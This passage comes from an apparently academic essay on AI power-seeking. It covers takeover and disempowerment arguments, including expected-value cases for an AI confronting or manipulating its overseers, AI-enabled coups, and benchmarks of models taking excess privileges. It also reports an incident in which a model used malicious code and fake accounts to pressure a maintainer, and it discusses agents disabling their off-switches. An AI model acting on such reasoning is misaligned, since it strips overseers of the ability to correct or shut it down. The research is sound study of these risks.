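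Only the seekers had a use for the ramps, so hiders that were only keeping their own options open would have left them alone. By locking the ramps away, the hiders limited their opponents' options without touching the seekers themselves. By about 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking up all the boxes too. They controlled their opponents by controlling objects, much as Lewis would have expected, but the designers had created the conflict through the rewards they set.

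### Would an AI's gain be humanity's loss?

Tarsney mentions three reasons to fear an AI system that has superhuman abilities and values power. Its success might leave humanity without power, which could be a catastrophe in itself. It might use its power to achieve final goals that are terrible for people. Or its best route to power might involve killing or enslaving anyone who could threaten it later.

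The first reason depends on rivalry. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it, and under what conditions the first would lead to the second. These are separate events, and Carlsmith's fifth premise, about the disempowerment of almost all of humanity, requires both.

If power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, Gallow sees no reason to assume that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum, because we don't know what the AI's ends are. He also suggests that a future without people might involve fewer choices, which is a useful warning against assuming that an agent that likes options would prefer to be alone. But counting decisions ignores where they lead. A robber who demands your money or your life gives you a new decision but worsens your prospects. Other people widen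 an agent's options by making offers and narrow them by making threats. An agent that could control people might keep the offers and get rid of the threats, so Gallow's suggestion is a better reason to doubt that it would wipe us out than to doubt that it would subjugate us.

An AI system might also avoid its rivals by leaving Earth. Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that many predictions of conflict assume an AI system must compete for the Earth. Machines don't need a habitable planet, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and plenty of rock. A capable system could build up industry there over decades while relying on people for precision parts and specialised tools. It would gradually become less dependent on anyone who could switch it off.

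Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which people may shut the system down at each step with probability p, and the system can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-off loss of C. If a running system earns 1 at each step and values each later step at 0.9 times the one before, its future is worth 10 with no risk of shutdown and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.3 if p is always 10%. Confrontation is then better if C is below 4.7. If the system will instead be out of reach after five steps of cooperating, cooperation is worth 6.9, and confrontation is better only if C is below 3.1. Potapov adds that C would be high in these early steps, because a fight would cut the system off from its suppliers.

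A route off the Earth makes conflict less attractive but doesn't rule it out, and Potapov doesn't claim that it does. People might be unable to promise credibly that they will keep cooperating, and the system might be unable to prove that it isn't waiting for a chance to act against them. Potapov expects that once nobody can switch the system off, it will have little left to fight over. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares pointed out that an agent with larger supplies in space could still take the Earth's too. People would be safe only if the Earth weren't worth the trouble or the system cared what happened to them.

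### When a kind system can manage its overseers

Caring about people may not be enough either. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that any goal that takes time can fail because somebody stops the agent first. An agent that regards its goal as settled will therefore count the human power to override it as an expected loss, equal to the probability of an override times the value it would destroy. If a project is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that people will intervene and halve its value, the expected loss is 5. The agent would give up as much as 5 to remove people's power to intervene.

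Clark lists four ways the agent can respond: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove them. A goal that really includes human welfare rules out removing humanity, because no one would be left to benefit. But the agent can still arrange things so that nobody ever uses the override.

Suppose a system runs a country's hospitals and wants its ten million patients to be healthy. A hundred regulators can switch it off, and might do so because of a lawsuit or an election. The system could send them selective reports until they would never consider it. Even if this ruined every regulator's life, total welfare would fall by just one part in 100,000. A system that only adds up welfare will manipulate its regulators whenever it expects the gain in welfare to exceed that loss. In Pettit's terms, the patients would be dominated even though they were well treated,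 like the slaves of a kindly master.

At least one AI system has already tried to influence a person by deceit. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, reports that in a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

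Clark describes conditions under which the incentive to manage the regulators weakens or disappears. If life under an unaccountable system is bad for everyone it governs, the loss falls on ten million people instead of a hundred, and managing the regulators may not be worth it. If the system's goal forbids deceiving an overseer, no gain can outweigh the deception. The incentive also weakens as the system succeeds, because once the chance of an override is down to 1%, the remaining loss in the earlier example is only 0.5.

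The most important condition is that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Suppose mistaken overrides set the hospital system back by 5 on average, but other overrides gain it 8 by catching its own errors. It then has a reason to keep the override working, even if it is certain of its goal. Clark admits that nobody knows how common settled agents will be, and that the argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The word "any" is therefore misleading in the claim that human override hinders any goal, because whether it does depends on how competent the agent thinks it is.

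### People who use AI to seize power

An AI system can also give some people power over others without wanting any for itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and any of them might refuse or talk. If a plot needs twenty people and each independently has a 95% chance of staying loyal to it, the chance that all twenty stay loyal is 36%. If AI systems replace most of them and the plot needs only three people, the chance is 86%.

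Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, for instance in an army. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. Arendt held that rulers depend on supporters, with the one exception of a ruler who has robot soldiers. Personally loyal AI systems would come close to that exception.

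This danger doesn't depend on whether machines would seek power, and perfect obedience would make it worse. It is the clearest modern case of what Lewis described, with AI in place of the aeroplane. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties, and no small group to have sole use of the most capable ones. A system can refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off, so the first measure need not conflict with human control, though it does make the system less obedient. The difficulty is deciding whose judgment counts when the person giving the order says it is lawful.

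### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any human or machine setting out to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI systems come to do these things better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want.

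Each step may make sense to whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to change the law.

Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's income, so that a general strike is a serious threat. If taxes on AI companies come to provide that 80% instead, strikers can put only part of the other 20% at risk, and the companies have most of the leverage. Hobbes thought subjects were fairly safe from their monarch because the monarch's riches and strength came from theirs, but a government funded mainly by AI companies would not get its riches and strength from its subjects.

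Labour isn't people's only source of influence. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. The main uncertainty in this scenario is whether such rights would last without economic weight behind them, and oil states offer some evidence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from it. Several other governments that live on oil have never had to give their citizens much say. This suggests that rights would be easier to secure while institutions still need people.

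## Measuring power in AI agents and training on the measure

A way to measure power would make it easier to tell whether people are losing power to AI systems, or whether a system is seeking it. If power is one quantity, different ways of measuring it should give similar answers. Researchers have scored AI agents on the wealth and influence they gain in games, on how much their actions change what happens next, and on whether they take more access than a job needs. Others have made a measure of power part of an agent's objective.

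### Power in text games

Pan and colleagues published an early test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 134 text-based games in which the player repeatedly picks an action from a list. Labels on the actions record their effects. An agent's power is the sum of its physical energy, its money, its influence on other characters' well-being, and its influence on social status. Its disutility is the number of times its actions make other characters worse off.

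Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games. Power and disutility are percentages of what an agent gets by choosing at random.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only to score points | 29.7 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained to score points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained only to score points, then steered away from harmful actions | 15.6 | 96 | 102 |

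The benchmark doesn't measure how much power a game requires, but the penalised agent's results give a rough estimate. It kept 89% of the points-only agent's advantage in points over random play, with a tenth of the extra power. Most of the power that the points-only agent gathered was therefore unnecessary for scoring. This doesn't show that the agent sought power, since it may have taken whichever actions scored best, some of which also brought money or status.

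Adding the four amounts together also requires an exchange rate between, say, money and physical energy. A different rate could change which agent looks more powerful.

### How much an agent's actions change what follows

Empowerment doesn't require such labels, but it takes a maximum over everything an agent could do. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead measures effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. Effective empowerment is how much knowing the agent's next action reduces uncertainty about a randomly chosen later state. The agent with the two lamp buttons has 1 bit of empowerment however it behaves. Its effective empowerment is 0.81 bits if it presses "on" three times out of four, and 0 if it always presses "on".

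Counting states doesn't work for language models, because two different sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues therefore turn each text into a list of numbers and train a network to recognise which later text belongs with which earlier one. They do this with and without information about the agent's action, and the difference gives the estimate of the agent's power. In small puzzles where they could also calculate the power directly, the estimate closely matched the calculated value.

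They then tested GPT-4o, o3 and two other models on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks. But a model could also have high effective empowerment for other reasons. Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts. Reaching many different pages raised its effective empowerment, but it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, and they had higher effective empowerment than larger models.

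In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could administer an online shop. Estimated empowerment rose when an agent typed valid details and stayed low when it typed invalid ones. The estimate could therefore help a supervisor notice important moments without listing them in advance. But the agents needed to log in to do their job, and the estimate might have risen just as much if they had broken into an account they didn't need. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and suggest using the estimate for preliminary screening.

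### Taking more than the job needs

To measure whether an AI agent takes more power than it needs, researchers have to define how much its task requires. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, look after a Linux computer, and defined the minimum access that each task required. For example, a model asked to create an account that can only read log files exceeds the minimum if it also gives itself permanent administrator rights. An AI judge looked for such cases, and people reviewed its judgments.

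The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it treated a list of coming tasks as permission to start on them, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. Warning models that they would be terminated if they failed too many tests didn't raise the average rate. When the researchers explicitly told a model to gather privileges, the judge flagged every run, so it could at least recognise blatant cases.

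The low rate depends on what counts as power-seeking. The researchers also sent models a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%, usually on the grounds that the message might be fake. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, but their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight, so at least some of the refusals could reasonably count. The tasks were also short, at most 25 turns each, which left little time for extra access to become useful.

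They also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary administrator commands that were standard practice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this kind of excess with a test in which agents can choose among tools that would each do the job. Many mainstream models picked a more powerful tool than they needed, or switched to one after a temporary failure. *FORTIS* (2026) also reports excessive privileges in ordinary use, with nobody trying to trick the agent, and calls this a structural tendency of current frontier models. To reduce such excess, Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, specified the permissions sufficient for each task and trained a small model to stay within them. In a test on 400 tasks, the training cut the rate of excess by 6.99 percentage points.

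A model that often uses more privileges than a task needs may just be avoiding the work of finding the right ones, so this behavior is weak evidence that the model values access. It is still dangerous, because a mistake made with administrator rights can do more damage.

Whether an agent has enough also depends on how far ahead we look. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, defines power-seeking as gaining control or resources beyond what an agent needs for short-term survival. An agent that attacks another is preserving itself if it would otherwise starve, but seeking power if it is already well supplied. By this standard, Hobbes's farmer is seeking power when he hires more guards to be safe next year.

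### Training an agent to leave its own power alone

Specifying the minimum for every task is laborious. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead compare each action with doing nothing. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goals. The agent's new reward for taking action a in state s is

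R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the main goal, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel, λ is 0.67, and there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 4 for one of them and 6 for the other. A shortcut would break a machine and reduce the 6 to 1, so the penalty is 0.67 × 5/10 = 0.34. Going round the machine would reduce the 6 only to 5.8, for a penalty of 0.01.

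The method also penalises gains in power. If people are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing might leave it able to collect only 1 for each goal. Disabling the switch would bring these values back to 4 and 6, a total change of 8, so the penalty would be 0.67 × 8/2 = 2.7. That is more than the robot can earn by delivering the parcel. If the method penalised only losses, the robot would face no penalty for disabling the switch.

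Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny simulated worlds, where an agent could do harm by, for example, wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. The method got the best outcome in all five worlds, compared with two for an ordinary learning agent and three for an earlier method that penalised only losses of reachable states. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one world five of them were enough. This is good evidence that the abilities to achieve unrelated goals tend to rise and fall together, at least in worlds with only a few objects. Turner later reported that the method scales to complex environments.

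A version of the penalty that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. An agent that did nothing for one step could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it at once seemed to change very little. The penalty can also be too strong. Finishing the task ended the episode and removed all the agent's abilities, so agents with a penalty weight λ above 1 never finished.

A more basic limitation is that the method tracks only the agent's own abilities. Suppose a robot with the only key locks a worker out of a storeroom. The robot's penalty would be small because it could unlock the door whenever an auxiliary goal required it, even though the worker could not get in.

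### Training an assistant to raise its user's power

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained programming assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the user. They reasoned that someone typing predictable text has little influence over what happens next. For each starting point in a finished program, they trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold.

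Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%, each given the words before it. The first three together have a probability of 77%, but all four have a probability of only 31%, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they accepted. But its suggestions were also about half as long, so the programmers may simply have liked shorter suggestions. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to importance. A variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little, and a predictable line of code might delete a customer's records.

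Ellis and colleagues warn that somebody could instead train an assistant to empower itself, which would create a general power-seeking agent. This kind of objective can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on whose power it raises.

### Weighing one person's power against another's

Helping one person can take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward.

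Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers many people. They define one person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum is over a wide range of possible goals. V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, allowing for their own mistakes and other people's behaviour. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

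Because the measure accounts for people's mistakes, giving a person more options can reduce their power. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option, a robot that maximises W will offer them about 19 options, while a robot that maximised their empowerment would offer as many as it could.

To combine power across people, the robot tries to minimise the sum of 1/2ᵂ over everyone. Suppose two people have two certain options each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one person with a single option, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain to the other person can bring the sum back down to 1.

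But this protection fails with three such people. The sum starts at 1.5. If one person drops to a single option and the other two rise to five each, it falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and the robot prefers the change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) generalises the rule by raising each 1/2ᵂ to a power ξ. One person's last choice is then safe against any gains by k others in the same position if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Setting ξ is a moral decision. Protecting one person's last choice against the gains of eight billion people would need a ξ of about 33, and the robot would then ignore almost everyone except those with the least power.

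In a small simulated world, a robot trained on the 2025 version of the objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, though it had not been told where the person wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham also list ways their objective could go wrong. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if that would help them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance through research that only it can understand. It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since self-preservation is useful for raising human power, just as it is for making paperclips. It might even disable its pause button if it considered itself very helpful. They add that in very large settings it may be unclear who counts as human.

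### Do the measures agree?

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure for one person. They prove that, under some assumptions, a person who can reliably achieve any of several goals must also have a certain amount of empowerment. One of the assumptions is that no outcome satisfies two goals.

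The reverse is false. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot gives them a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals. At each step they can flip one switch or none, so they have eight choices, which is 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. Another robot lets them reach any of the four goals, which gives them 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the switchboard, even though the person can't use it to achieve any of their goals.

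Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested less contrived cases, in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and the goal-based measure ranked a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. The researchers also calculated how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happened, a quantity that lies between the other two. The state that scored highest on this quantity also scored highest on empowerment in 57.8% of environments, and on the goal-based measure in 41.8%, compared with 2% expected by chance. But the test made agreement more likely because every outcome was a possible goal, and agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

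For language models, no such comparison exists between the game scores, the empowerment estimates and the tests for excess. These measures would probably give conflicting results in some important cases. If a model logs in because its task requires it, it gains empowerment but takes nothing in excess. A model that secretly adds its own key to a computer's administrator account has clearly exceeded its task, but its effective empowerment may hardly change until it uses the key.

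Part of this disagreement is about how to measure the same ability. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of power can predict every kind of random agent is a reason to expect some of that disagreement to remain. The tests for excess measure conduct, meaning whether a model takes more power than a task needs. A model could do so, or not, however much power it has.
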